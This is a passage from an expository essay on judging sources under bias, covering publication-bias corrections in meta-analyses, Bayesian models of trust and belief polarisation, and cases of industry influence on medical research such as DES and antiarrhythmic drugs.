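PET-PEESE came fairly close on average, but its errors on single topics were about as large as those of the other corrections, and it missed four of the eight effects that the replications found. The other version of Andrews and Kasy's method had a ratio of 1.04 but produced an answer for only five topics. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis did best overall, though in 12 of the 15 cases it reached no firm conclusion about whether there was an effect. Leaving the question open may be the right response to a small and heavily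 selected literature.

The size of the correction differs between fields. Bartoš (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine*, reports results for more than 68,000 meta-analyses. Adjusting for selection lowered the median effect from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine, from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics.

A meta-analysis and a replication can differ for reasons other than publication bias. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) argue that Kvarven and colleagues assumed publication bias caused the gap when they blamed the bias corrections for failing to close it. Lewis and colleagues tested this assumption by considering the worst possible selection for publication.

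If journals are five times as likely to publish significant positive results as other results, counting each of the others five times corrects for this preference. Suppose 15 significant studies average 0.6 and five equally precise insignificant ones average 0.1. The plain average is 0.475, and the corrected one is about 0.29. As the assumed preference for significant results grows, the corrected average approaches 0.1, the average of the insignificant studies.

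Lewis and colleagues calculated this lower limit for 13 of the topics by discarding every significant positive result. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but for eight topics the effect was still larger than in the replication. They suggest that some of the gap is real. Researchers often adapt their materials to the people they study, while a large replication uses the same materials everywhere. One project on prejudice, for instance, asked about Muslims at 34 of its 35 sites, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differed.

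This is a strong argument against attributing the whole gap to selection on significance. It is weaker against other kinds of selection, because the limit assumes that journals do not also favour larger estimates among the insignificant ones. The meta-analyses were still informative, because topics with larger published effects also tended to have larger effects in the replications (correlation 0.72).

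*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides two further cases, both from research on infants. Published studies of babies' preference for the way adults talk to them gave an average effect of 0.69, but a replication in 67 laboratories found 0.35. A selection model fitted to the published studies raised the estimate to 0.92, which was the wrong direction. Published studies of whether infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones gave an average effect of 0.33, which the model raised to 0.36. The replication found no sign of a preference, as 49 percent of infants chose the helper.

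Li and colleagues therefore take the strength of selection from outside the literature they are correcting. Evidence from other meta-analyses in developmental psychology suggests that journals in the field are 4.7 times as likely to publish significant positive results as other results, and Li and colleagues weight the studies accordingly. In simulations with strong selection, uncorrected forecasts were too high more than 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 55 percent for corrected ones, though these corrections used the true strength of selection, which a real analyst has to guess. Correction also reduced the overestimates for the real replications, but in the study of helpers no method produced 95 percent intervals that contained 95 percent of the laboratories' results.

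Simulations tend to make these methods look better than they are. As Bartoš and colleagues point out, a selection model usually does well when the simulated journals follow exactly the rule it assumes. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a shared, growing set of simulations so that researchers can at least compare methods under the same conditions. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) recommends estimating how large the bias might be instead of testing whether there is any, though neither proposal supplies the missing results.

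### Other sources as checks

A receiver who can't audit a source may be able to consult another one. The second source helps less if it is likely to be wrong in the same way as the first.

Suppose a second news source favours state B and changes some of its *a*s to "b"s, again at an unknown rate with a flat prior. If A is true, the first source can never prove it, but the second eventually will unless it changes more than two thirds of its *a*s, because it will report "a" more often than it could if B were true. If B is true, the first source will eventually reveal it unless it changes more than two thirds of its *b*s. A receiver who follows both sources for long enough therefore has a 2 in 3 chance of becoming certain of the state, whether it is A or B. If both sources favoured A, the chance would be 8 in 9 if B were true and zero if A were true.

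If neither source reveals the truth, each record favours its source's side by 3 to 1, and the receiver is back at even odds. He can learn more if both sources report on the same signals. The first never says "b" falsely and the second never says "a" falsely, so he can trust any report they agree on. This works only if they don't collude or make mistakes.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when sources share a bias. Ten reviewers who each averaged the published trials of the older antidepressants would all have found an effect size of about 0.41, without providing any evidence about the missing trials. Laboratories in a field can also share a bias when one company funds most of them. A replication that copies the original protocol also copies any flaw in it.

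Even a small chance that sources are copying one another can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose an expert will endorse a drug with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Five independent endorsements favour the drug by 243 to 1. If there is a 10 percent chance that all five are repeating a single opinion, the ratio is only 19 to 1. With 20 unanimous experts, it falls below 7 to 1, and with more it approaches 3 to 1, the value of one endorsement. Twenty independent experts would probably not all endorse even a drug that works, so their unanimity suggests copying.

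Several sources are not always easier to trust than one. *On the Assessed Strength of Agents' Bias* (Landes and Osimani, 2020) compares a single scientist who makes several reports with a group of independent scientists who make one each. Before any reports arrive, the single scientist is more likely to be biased than the whole group is. But if all the reports go against the interests of the scientists' sponsors, it can become more likely that everyone in the group is biased than that the single scientist is.

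Suppose each scientist has a 70 percent chance of being biased, and an unwelcome report is ten times as likely from an unbiased scientist as from a biased one. Before any reports, the probability that all five members of a group are biased is about 17 percent. If each then makes one unwelcome report, it falls to 0.024 percent. If a single scientist makes all five reports, the probability that she is biased falls from 70 percent to 0.002 percent. This probability is lower because all five reports are evidence about whether she is biased, while the group provides only one report per member.

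Landes and Osimani prove that, with two scientists, the reversal must happen if each has at most a 1 in 3 chance of being unbiased and unwelcome reports are at least four times as likely from an unbiased scientist as from a biased one. The result concerns trust in the scientists, so it does not mean that one source is better evidence about the drug. It assumes that a scientist's reports are independent of one another given the truth and whether she is biased, which excludes a biased scientist who admits a few failures to earn trust for later claims.

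## Judging a source by whether its reports seem plausible

A receiver who has no audit, register or second source to check a report against can still compare it with what he already believes. If the report seems improbable to him, he can believe the claim a little more and trust the source a little less. This can be correct Bayesian reasoning, but it is easy to get wrong. A community that judges sources this way can split into camps that no longer learn from each other.

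### A source that may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of how to judge a source by its reports in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable, and always reports correctly whether a claim is true, or unreliable, and says "true" with probability a whether or not the claim is true. The receiver starts with a probability h that the claim is true and a probability t that the source is reliable (his trust in it), and a single report changes both.

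Suppose he gives the claim 30 percent and the source 50 percent, and a is 1/2. The source says that the claim is true.

| Claim | Source | Probability before | Chance of the report | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 15% | 1 | 15% | 37.5% |
| True | Unreliable | 15% | 1/2 | 7.5% | 18.75% |
| False | Reliable | 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Unreliable | 35% | 1/2 | 17.5% | 43.75% |

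The products add up to 40 percent, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the claim has risen from 30 to 56 percent, while trust in the source has fallen from 50 to 37.5 percent.

Trust falls here because the receiver expected a reliable source to say "true" with probability h, which is 30 percent, and an unreliable one to say it half the time. If he had initially thought the claim 90 percent likely, the same report would have raised his trust to 64 percent. When a is 1, the unreliable source always says "true", as a salesman might, and hearing "true" can't raise the receiver's trust.

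Agreement from other sources can restore trust in the first. If a second, independent source with the same prior trust also says "true", the claim's probability rises to 79 percent and trust in the first source recovers to 53 percent. A third such source raises these figures to 92 and 61 percent. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in people's trust. Trust fell again when participants learned that the sources were partly dependent, for example because they had all attended the same poor school.

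Real witnesses rarely answer at random, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that a receiver often doesn't know how a source would go wrong, and random answers are a convenient way to represent that ignorance. The model also assumes that, before the report, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent. This is reasonable for most claims, since whether vaccines cause autism has no effect on the honesty of the person talking about them. It fails for some claims about human psychology. If people in general suffer from confirmation bias, the person reporting this probably does too.

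### Counting the same doubt twice

The likelihood ratio of the report in favour of the claim is

1 + t/((1 − t) × a),

which is 3 in the example. It does not contain h. The receiver's doubt about the claim has its full effect through his prior odds of 3 to 7, and the strength of the report depends only on what he thought of the source before he heard it.

He is right to lower his trust in the source to 37.5 percent after the report, and he should use that figure when the source reports on an unrelated subject. But if he also uses it to weigh the same report, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 2.2, and his probability for the claim rises to only 49 percent instead of 56. This counts his prior belief about the claim twice, once in the prior odds and again in his lowered trust.

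The mistake gets worse as claims become more surprising. A receiver who gives a claim a 1 percent probability should move to 2.9 percent after the report. If he first lowers his trust in the source because the claim is improbable, and then updates using that lower trust, he moves only to 1.04 percent. Someone who reasons this way will learn almost nothing from a single report of anything he considers unlikely.

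Double counting can also occur when one source makes a series of reports. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for sources that lie as well as sources that guess. It represents trust as a probability distribution over x, the chance that a report from the source is true, ranging from 0 for a perfect liar to 1 for a perfect witness. According to Merdes and colleagues, researchers using this model have treated repeated reports from one source as independent to keep the computation manageable.

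Suppose a receiver gives a claim a 30 percent probability and hears a source make it three times. He thinks every value of x, the source's chance of telling the truth, is equally likely. Since he has no reason to think the source tends either to lie or to tell the truth, he should stay at 30 percent. In Olsson's model, the first report does leave him there. But because the claim seemed improbable, his average estimate of x falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so he now thinks the source slightly more likely to lie than to tell the truth. The second report therefore lowers the claim's probability to 25 percent, and the third lowers it to 16 percent. He has counted his original doubt as new evidence against the claim. To avoid this, he would have to track the joint probabilities of the claim and x, as the receiver does when updating on the news source's bias and the state of the world together.

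Even when he makes no such mistake, he is only checking the source against his own beliefs. If he is 90 percent sure of something false, his trust in a source falls from 50 to 17 percent when it contradicts him and rises to 64 percent when it agrees. Merdes and colleagues argue that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem of testimony, in which someone who depends on others for information must also use that information to work out whom to trust.

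### How two receivers move apart

People who see the same mixed evidence sometimes end up disagreeing more. Psychologists often explain this as biased assimilation, in which people process evidence in a way that protects their existing beliefs. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that two people who follow the Bovens–Hartmann model correctly can also end up disagreeing more.

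In their example, Alice and Bob are jurors. Alice thinks the defendant is 75 percent likely to be guilty, and Bob thinks 25 percent. Alice trusts one source at 60 percent and another at 40 percent, and Bob does the reverse. Both set a at 0.4. The source Alice trusts more reports evidence of guilt, and the one Bob trusts more reports evidence of innocence. Alice gives more weight to the evidence of guilt, so her probability of guilt rises to 87 percent, while Bob's falls to 20 percent.

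This happens because they have different opinions of the sources, not because they started with different views about guilt. If both had started at 50 percent, Alice would have moved to 69 percent and Bob to 43. If they had started with each other's views about guilt, the same reports would have brought them closer together, with Alice at 43 percent and Bob at 70.

Henderson and Gebharter also prove that the two cannot move in opposite directions after a single report, because a report that the claim is true always favours it, however little they trust the source. With two conflicting reports, their trust in the sources can drive them further apart, with the more confident one moving up and the other moving down, in at most a quarter of the possible combinations. (This counts every level of trust as equally likely.)

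The model explains the best-known experiment on the subject poorly, as Henderson and Gebharter acknowledge. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. But the participants knew nothing about the studies beforehand, so they had no reason to trust one more than the other.

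Double counting would fit the pattern better. Suppose a supporter gives deterrence a 90 percent probability, an opponent gives it 10 percent, and both trust each study at 50 percent, with a at 1/2. The studies should cancel out. But if each person judges the studies by their conclusions and then uses that judgement to weigh the same studies, the supporter rises to 97 percent and the opponent falls to 3 percent. This does not show that the participants reasoned this way. In later experiments, only some people became more extreme, and they did so rather infrequently.

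Disagreement on one subject can also spread to another without anyone making an error. Suppose Alice gives a claim 80 percent and Bob gives it 20 percent, and both trust each of two sources at 50 percent, with a = 1/2. One source says the claim is true and the other says it is false. Neither Alice nor Bob changes their mind about the claim, but Alice now trusts the source that agreed with her at 53 percent and the other at 13 percent, and Bob's trust in them is the reverse. If the sources then disagree in the same way about an unrelated claim that Alice and Bob both consider a toss-up, Alice will move to 70 percent and Bob to 30 percent. Someone who knew their opinions on the first claim could now predict their opinions on the second.

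### Distrusting people who disagree

In these examples, the receiver judges a source by its report, but he could also judge it by its other opinions. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) study what happens to a community of scientists who do this. They have in mind disputes such as the one over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each side dismisses the other's evidence.

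The scientists choose between two treatments, A and B. They all know that A works half the time, but not whether B works slightly more or slightly less often. B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those whose belief is above 50 percent try B a fixed number of times and tell everyone the results. The others use A and learn nothing new from doing so.

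The scientists report honestly, but they do not fully believe one another. They use Jeffrey's rule, which is a way to update on evidence that may not have occurred:

new P(H) = c × P(H | E) + (1 − c) × P(H | not E).

H is the hypothesis that B is better, E is the reported result, and c is the listener's confidence that the result is real. O'Connor and Weatherall make c fall as the distance d between the two scientists' beliefs grows, at a rate set by a mistrust factor m:

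c = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E)).

When m × d is below 1, putting this value of c into Jeffrey's rule gives

new P(H) = (1 − m × d) × P(H | E) + m × d × P(H).

The listener takes a weighted average of the belief she would have if she accepted the report and the belief she already had. At a distance of 1/m or more, she ignores the report completely.

For example, suppose m is 2 and B works 60 percent of the time if it is better. A scientist who is 60 percent confident that B is better tries it ten times and has seven successes, which raises his confidence to 88 percent. A colleague who was at 30 percent accepts part of the evidence and moves to 45. Both moved towards the truth, but the gap between them grew from 30 to 43 points, so she will give his next report less weight. A colleague who started at 20 percent would have moved only to 27, which would leave her 61 points away from him, far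 enough that she would ignore his next report.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 2 to 20 scientists, 1 to 100 trials per round, a success rate for B between 50.1 and 80 percent, and a mistrust level m between 0 and 3. Every scientist heard from all the others. When m was 0, the community always reached a consensus, usually the right one. Across all the settings, 40 percent of runs ended in a correct consensus, 10 percent in a false one and 50 percent in a stable split. In a split, some scientists were more than 99 percent sure of B, and the rest preferred A and held beliefs too far from the first group's to be influenced by its evidence. These percentages depend on which settings the researchers included, but greater mistrust consistently produced more splits and left more scientists with the wrong belief.

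The community can split permanently only if m is above 1, because otherwise no two scientists can be far enough apart to ignore each other completely. At m = 1, the community always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long on average as it did without mistrust.

In another version, a listener whose beliefs are far enough from the reporter's treats a report as evidence for the opposite conclusion. One camp's confidence in B then rises above 99 percent, and the other's falls below 1 percent. Splits become slightly more common, and more scientists usually end up wrong, because the enthusiasts for B turn moderates against it whom other moderates might have persuaded.

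In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor give the scientists several questions and measure how far apart their beliefs are across all of them. Two scientists who differ by 30 points on each of three questions are 52 points apart by this measure. With m at 2, they ignore each other on all three. If they considered only one question, they would give each other's reports 40 percent of full weight. The scientists form factions whose members agree with one another on every question, even though the questions are unrelated.

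### Trust and trustworthiness

Zack Davis reproduced the model with his own code in *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*. A typical run had 200 agents and three questions, with B succeeding 51 percent of the time and m set at 2. After 20 rounds of 50 trials, some agents had found the truth on all three questions, and the others had formed factions that were each wrong about at least one.

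Weatherall and O'Connor describe the agents' distrust as defensible for each individual but harmful to the community. Davis thinks the fault is instead that the agents' trust does not match how trustworthy the others are. Distrusting people because of their beliefs makes sense only if people with those beliefs tend to produce misleading evidence. In the model they don't, because everyone is honest.

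Davis is right that the model's agents have a misspecified picture of their sources, like the receiver who discounts an honest news source until he believes the opposite of the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that their model leaves out the situations in which discounting makes sense, and they cite Holman and Bruner's finding that distrust helps a community with one biased agent. But Davis's diagnosis does not help an agent decide what to do, because she cannot see that everyone is honest, and a colleague's apparent mistakes may be the best evidence she has about him.

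One commenter on the post offered what they said were guesses about this difficulty. If agents sometimes misreport evidence in favour of what they believe, distrusting those who disagree might work better than accepting every report. Agents who accept everything would not split into factions, but if most of them started out wrong, they might all end up wrong. The commenter thought some strategies could still find the truth despite a fair amount of misreporting, though they would learn more slowly. If there were too much misreporting relative to the strength of the real evidence, no strategy would work, and the commenter suspected that many real questions are like this.

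Another commenter proposed never ignoring anyone completely, so that enough evidence would eventually bring everyone to the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall had tried a similar rule and found that the splits were no longer permanent, but could last so long that the change made little difference. The commenter also suggested that agents who prefer A should occasionally try B, which would give them evidence that didn't come through anyone they distrust.

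This commenter also noticed that the agents' final beliefs depend on the order in which they hear the evidence, which should not happen in Bayesian updating. Suppose m is 2 and an agent at 40 percent hears from an enthusiast at 95 percent and a moderate at 60 percent, each with results that favour B by 4 to 1. If the enthusiast speaks first, she ignores him, and the moderate then moves her to 60 percent. If the moderate speaks first, she is already at 60 percent when the enthusiast speaks, which is close enough for her to listen, and she ends up at 67 percent. Davis's version of the rule is the weighted average given above, although he thought he had simplified the original by leaving out the prior probability of the evidence, so *Scientific Polarization* has the same problem. The distance rule may plausibly describe how people behave, but a consistent Bayesian with doubts about her colleagues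 would not follow it.

### Does it help to allow for misinformation?

An agent may know how common misinformation is without knowing who spreads it. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) simulates communities of 64 agents in this position. The agents choose between A and B as before, with B succeeding 50.1 percent of the time, and run 64 trials per round. Some are unreliable. Careless agents report the equivalent of fair coin tosses, and deceptive agents report each success as a failure and vice versa.

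Ball and colleagues compared agents who accepted every report with agents who used Jeffrey's rule and set their confidence in each report equal to the share of reliable agents. The table shows, from 500 runs for each setting, how often the communities that reached a consensus reached the right one. With no misinformation, 97.8 percent of them did.

| Share of reliable agents | Careless, ignored | Careless, heeded | Deceptive, ignored | Deceptive, heeded |
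|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 97.7% | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 70.0% | 96.9% | 1.8% | 93.8% |

Ball and colleagues conclude that taking misinformation into account makes a community more accurate but usually slower. Their figures show the slowdown mainly for careless agents. When only a quarter of agents were reliable, communities that took misinformation into account needed a median of 1,315 rounds to reach the truth, compared with 847 for those that ignored it. With deceptive agents, communities that took it into account were faster when half or three quarters of their agents were reliable. At half, for instance, they took 633 rounds instead of 1,118.

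The results for heeding deceptive agents are surprisingly good. When half the agents reverse their results, their reports should cancel out those of the honest half, and discounting all reports equally should not reveal the truth. An agent's own trials cannot explain the success, because 633 rounds of them would provide about half a bit of evidence on average, and moving from even odds to 99 percent confidence takes more than six bits. When three quarters of agents reverse their results, the reports as a whole favour the wrong treatment, and an agent who knew this should count them as evidence against that treatment instead of giving them less weight. Something other than the discount therefore seems to have helped these communities, so the finding that accepting every report does harm is more reliable than the finding that discounting helps.

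Knowing the overall share of unreliable agents also helps little if those agents are unusually influential. Ball and colleagues simulated a network based on the emails of 1,005 people at a research institution, all of whom accepted every report. When the ten best-connected people were made deceptive, the average belief in B took 60 percent longer to reach 70 percent, measured by the median time. A discount based on the share of unreliable people would have been less than 1 percent.

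Knowing about misinformation can prevent agreement. In *Learning in a Post-Truth World*, a large population wants to know whether the state of the world is L or R. Each person receives one message, which is genuine news with probability 1 − q and misinformation with probability q. Genuine news is correct with probability p. A share r of the misinformation supports R. Everyone knows p and q, but nobody knows r.

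The model compares Bayesians with naive agents. Naive agents take their messages at face value and then adopt the average of everyone's beliefs. Bayesians infer all the messages from one another's beliefs and account for the misinformation.

Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.25, every value of r is equally likely, the true state is L, and 64 percent of the misinformation argues for R. About 54 percent of all messages then say L. The same share would say L if the state were R and only 4 percent of the misinformation argued for R. The Bayesians cannot tell these two cases apart, so each ends up with their original belief. Those who favoured R conclude that almost all the misinformation argues for L. The naive agents arrive at an average probability of 49.5 percent for R, so they all choose L.

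In the model, a society fails to learn if anyone makes the wrong choice. When r is drawn at random, societies of Bayesians fail 40 percent of the time and societies of naive agents fail 20 percent of the time. More generally, Bayesians do better than naive agents when there is little misinformation and worse once it passes a threshold, provided that both the original beliefs and the possible values of r cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Bayesians can also all move in the wrong direction if they start out thinking the true explanation of the messages is less likely than the false one.

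Whether Bayesian or naive updating does better depends heavily on the standard. In the example, the Bayesians fail in 40 percent of cases, but those who originally favoured the truth still choose correctly, and they make up half the society if the original beliefs are symmetric. The naive agents fail in only 20 percent of cases, but then everyone chooses wrongly. The average share of people who choose wrongly is therefore 20 percent in both societies. The Bayesians also become certain of the truth in the other 60 percent of cases, while the naive agents barely lean towards it when they succeed. Naive updating has a clear advantage only where nearly everyone has to make the right choice, as may be the case with vaccination.

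## The proposals of Holman, Bruner and Manheim

For more than twenty years, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomised trials with over 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. But the manufacturers' entry in a reference book that many doctors consulted daily left out such results until 1969, and company salesmen kept recommending the drug whatever doctors told them.

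Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, use the case of DES to introduce the intransigent source, which keeps promoting one conclusion whatever the evidence. A biased researcher who cared about the truth would eventually have given up on DES. Holman and Bruner ask how an intransigent source affects a community of honest doctors, and how the doctors could protect themselves.

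### One company among honest doctors

The doctors in the model work much like O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists in the previous section. In every round, each doctor gives all her patients whichever drug, A or B, she currently thinks is better. She counts results from the other doctors in her network as if they were her own. Both models build on earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

The company tests only its own drug, B. If B's true success rate is p, the company's results come from a distribution with success rate p + b, where b is the strength of the bias. The doctors don't know b, and in the first version of the model they treat the company's results like any colleague's.

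Suppose A works 51 percent of the time, B works 50 percent of the time and the company's bias is 3 points. Even if all the doctors start with the right beliefs and use A, they will not all keep using it. Only the company is producing data on B, and its data show a success rate of about 53 percent. Eventually one doctor's estimate for B rises above her estimate for A, and she switches. Her own patients then recover 50 percent of the time, which lowers the estimate for B, both for her and for everyone who hears from her. But once the doctors are all using A again, the company is again the only one testing B. Holman and Bruner conclude that the community can never settle permanently on the better drug.

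A rough calculation gives the number of doctors whose results with B would offset the company's. If k doctors and the company each give B to the same number of patients, the pooled success rate is 50 + 3/(k + 1) percent, which equals A's 51 percent when k is 2. So in the long run, an average of two doctors must be giving their patients B, the worse drug. In general the number is b/g − 1, where b is the company's bias and g is the true difference between the drugs. If b is smaller than g, B looks worse than A even in the company's own reports, so the company can disrupt the community permanently only if b is larger than g.

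The calculation implies that if six doctors all hear from one another, four of them, or 67 percent, will be using the better drug at any time. In the simulations, 63 percent used it over the last 1,000 of 2,000 rounds. This fell to 42 percent, close to the calculated 44 percent, when the six doctors formed a wheel, with one at the hub who heard from everyone and five on the rim who heard only from the hub and their two neighbours. Raising the bias to 8 points is much worse, because offsetting it would take seven doctors.

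The first remedy is therefore to connect doctors more closely. Zollman had found that sparse networks are more reliable when everyone is honest, because a run of bad results with the better drug doesn't lead everyone to abandon it at once. But when the network includes a biased company, every unbiased test of B helps anyone who hears about it, so a dense network needs fewer doctors to do the testing. Those doctors can never stop testing, however, and Holman and Bruner regard closer connection as a second-best solution.

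### Choosing whom to trust

The second remedy lets each doctor decide how much weight to give each source. She has a bin for every doctor and one for the company, and each bin starts with between 0 and 100 balls. The weight w that she gives a source is its share of all her balls. When a source reports s successes in N patients, her new estimate of the drug's success rate is

(α + w × s)/(α + β + w × N),

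where α and β are her running totals of successes and failures. With a weight of 0.1, a report of 58 successes in 100 patients counts as 5.8 successes in 10.

She also uses the report to decide how far to trust the source in future. She works out a t-score, which is the distance between the reported success rate and the rate she expected, measured in standard errors. The number of balls in the source's bin then changes by

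Λ × (1.96 − |t|),

where Λ is a positive constant that sets the speed. The figure of 1.96 is the usual cutoff for statistical significance, which a large sample would exceed by chance about one time in twenty if her expectation were correct. So the only thing that moves her trust is how surprising a result is in the light of what she already believes. Who paid for the study makes no difference, and neither do the source's opinions.

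Suppose she rightly expects B to work half the time, and the company reports 58 successes in 100 patients. That is about 1.6 standard errors from what she expected, so the company gains roughly a third of Λ. If it reports 290 successes in 500, the success rate is the same but the t-score is about 3.6, and the company loses more than one and a half times Λ. An honest colleague's reports will have an average |t| of about 0.8, so the colleague gains an average of 1.16 × Λ per round.

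In simulations with success rates of 51 and 50 percent and a bias of 8 points, doctors in a fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug. When they could choose whom to trust, they prescribed it 80 percent of the time. Often, every doctor gave the company almost no weight and gave all the other doctors roughly equal weight. In some runs, a minority kept listening to the company. It had helped form their opinion of the drug, so its reports didn't seem odd to them.

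The community also did better when the company's bias was large, as well as when each report covered more patients. The reason is easy to see from the size of bias that makes the company lose more trust than it gains, on average, with a doctor who expects a success rate of 50 percent:

| Patients per report | Bias above which the company loses trust |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
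| 250 | 6 points |
| 500 | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point |

Holman and Bruner suggest that something like their rule may be better than the current practice of giving equally well-designed trials the same weight, whoever ran them. They cite an estimate that 89 to 98 percent of company-funded trials favour the funder's product. The British advisory agency NICE once considered giving industry-funded studies less weight, but decided against it.

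### Where the trust rule fails

The most dangerous biases are large enough to make B look better than A but too small to get the company excluded from the network. When the drugs differ by 1 point and each report covers 500 patients, this range runs from 1 point to about 4. It would disappear only if each report covered about 9,400 patients.

Within that range the rule gives some protection, because honest doctors gain balls faster than the company does. If the bias is 3 points and a doctor expects exactly 50 percent, the company ends up with a little under half as much weight as an honest colleague who tests the same drug. If her estimate has already risen to 51 percent, the company ends up with about four fifths as much weight as the colleague.

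Giving the company's data less weight is also a weak correction. A doctor who knew that the company added 8 points could subtract them and use all of its data. The trust rule treats the data as a smaller sample with the same inflated success rate. If nobody else is testing B, a small weight only delays the doctor from reaching an estimate of 58 percent. To avoid this, she has to cut the company's weight to almost nothing or hear from other people who are testing the drug.

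An honest source can lose trust too. One strange result does little harm, since a source whose report is three standard errors from what the doctor expected loses only about as many balls as an honest source gains in an average round. A lasting difference is more serious. If a colleague treats sicker patients, and B works for only 42 percent of them, he will lose trust just as a company that inflates its results by 8 points does. This can't happen in Holman and Bruner's simulations, in which every honest doctor's patients respond to a drug at the same rate.

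The doctor's own mistakes can also make honest sources look dishonest. Suppose the company has persuaded her that B works 58 percent of the time. The company's reports now look normal to her, but a colleague's accurate report of 250 successes in 500 patients is 3.6 standard errors from what she expects, so she trusts the colleague less. She also has a bin for her own results, so she may even come to distrust those. Under this rule, a doctor who had believed the DES salesmen would have lowered her trust in the four trials that contradicted them.

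A one-sample test of this kind also doesn't account for how little she may know, because it treats her expectation as a fixed number whether it rests on data from 10,000 patients or on a guess. The change in trust takes effect only from the next round, so the rule avoids double counting within a single report, but not over a series of reports.

Holman and Bruner simulated only one biased source. With several, the outcome depends on whether most of the sources testing B are biased, and the proportion among them can be very different from that in the whole community. Suppose ten sources test B on 500 patients each, a doctor starts by trusting them equally, and six of them inflate their results by 8 points. Her estimate will move towards 54.8 percent. The honest reports will then be 4.8 points below her estimate, or more than two standard errors, while the inflated ones will be only 3.2 points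 above it. She will therefore trust the honest sources less and the biased ones more, and her estimate will rise further. If only four of the ten were biased, the same process would bring her estimate closer to the truth.

### A biased field of honest researchers

Companies can also create a majority without persuading or bribing anyone. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with drugs for irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias). Because arrhythmias preceded most heart attacks, many cardiologists believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. Lown's group judged the drugs by whether patients died. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert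 Winkle, measured whether the arrhythmias went away, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

Drug companies funded the researchers who counted arrhythmias. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate antiarrhythmic drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, they cancelled his contracts. The well-funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on official panels. Counting arrhythmias became the standard measure, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

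Morganroth held the same views before the companies became involved, and Holman and Bruner grant that every researcher involved was honest. The companies changed which methods flourished, much as natural selection changes a population without changing any individual.

They return to the network model to show that this can happen even if money has no effect on anyone's judgement, and they make three changes. Researchers differ in how many trials they run per round. Each has a method of measuring success, so the drug may appear to work better in one researcher's trials than in another's. From time to time, a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials in the field.

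Each round, the company funds F extra trials for every researcher whose method makes its drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. If five of twenty researchers use such methods and everyone runs 75 trials, the five will train a quarter of the newcomers. If the company pays for another 100 trials each, they will train 44 percent, and their results will also have more influence on everyone's beliefs in the meantime.

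In simulations with 20 researchers, where giving no treatment succeeded 50 percent of the time and giving the drug 45 percent, even modest funding made the community considerably less likely to settle on the truth. The effect depends on some variety in methods, because the company has nobody to select if everyone measures success in the same accurate way. But variety did harm even without the company, because a community could drift towards a misleading method by chance.

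Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funds every researcher who runs at least 75 trials. This made matters worse, because industry funding could help researchers qualify for public money. A researcher who could run only 60 trials alone, for example, would reach 80 with 20 paid for by the company. When the agency ignored trials that industry had paid for, its funding helped the community considerably. However, reviewers may resist ignoring good scientific work just because industry paid for it.

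Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, looks at the law instead. Rules on the evidence a company needs to sell a drug reduce the variety of methods, which leaves the company less room for selection. Patents can increase companies' influence by making them rich enough to reshape a field. Reducing variety is risky, however. If the regulator had required everyone to count arrhythmias, the mistake would have been harder to discover.

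Industrial selection is difficult for any rule that judges sources one at a time. The studies were accurate about arrhythmias, so a reader who checked them for exaggeration would have found none. A reader who discounted industry-funded studies would not have discounted the work of researchers who had adopted the same measure without industry funding. Under the trust rule, a cardiologist who had come to believe from the field that the drugs were effective would have been surprised by a study of deaths and trusted it less.

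### Real results, chosen to mislead

A company can also benefit from funding research on something other than its own product. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who produced sound evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer. This helped the industry by drawing attention to another cause of the disease. In 1954 the industry also sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted favourable research and questioned the rest.

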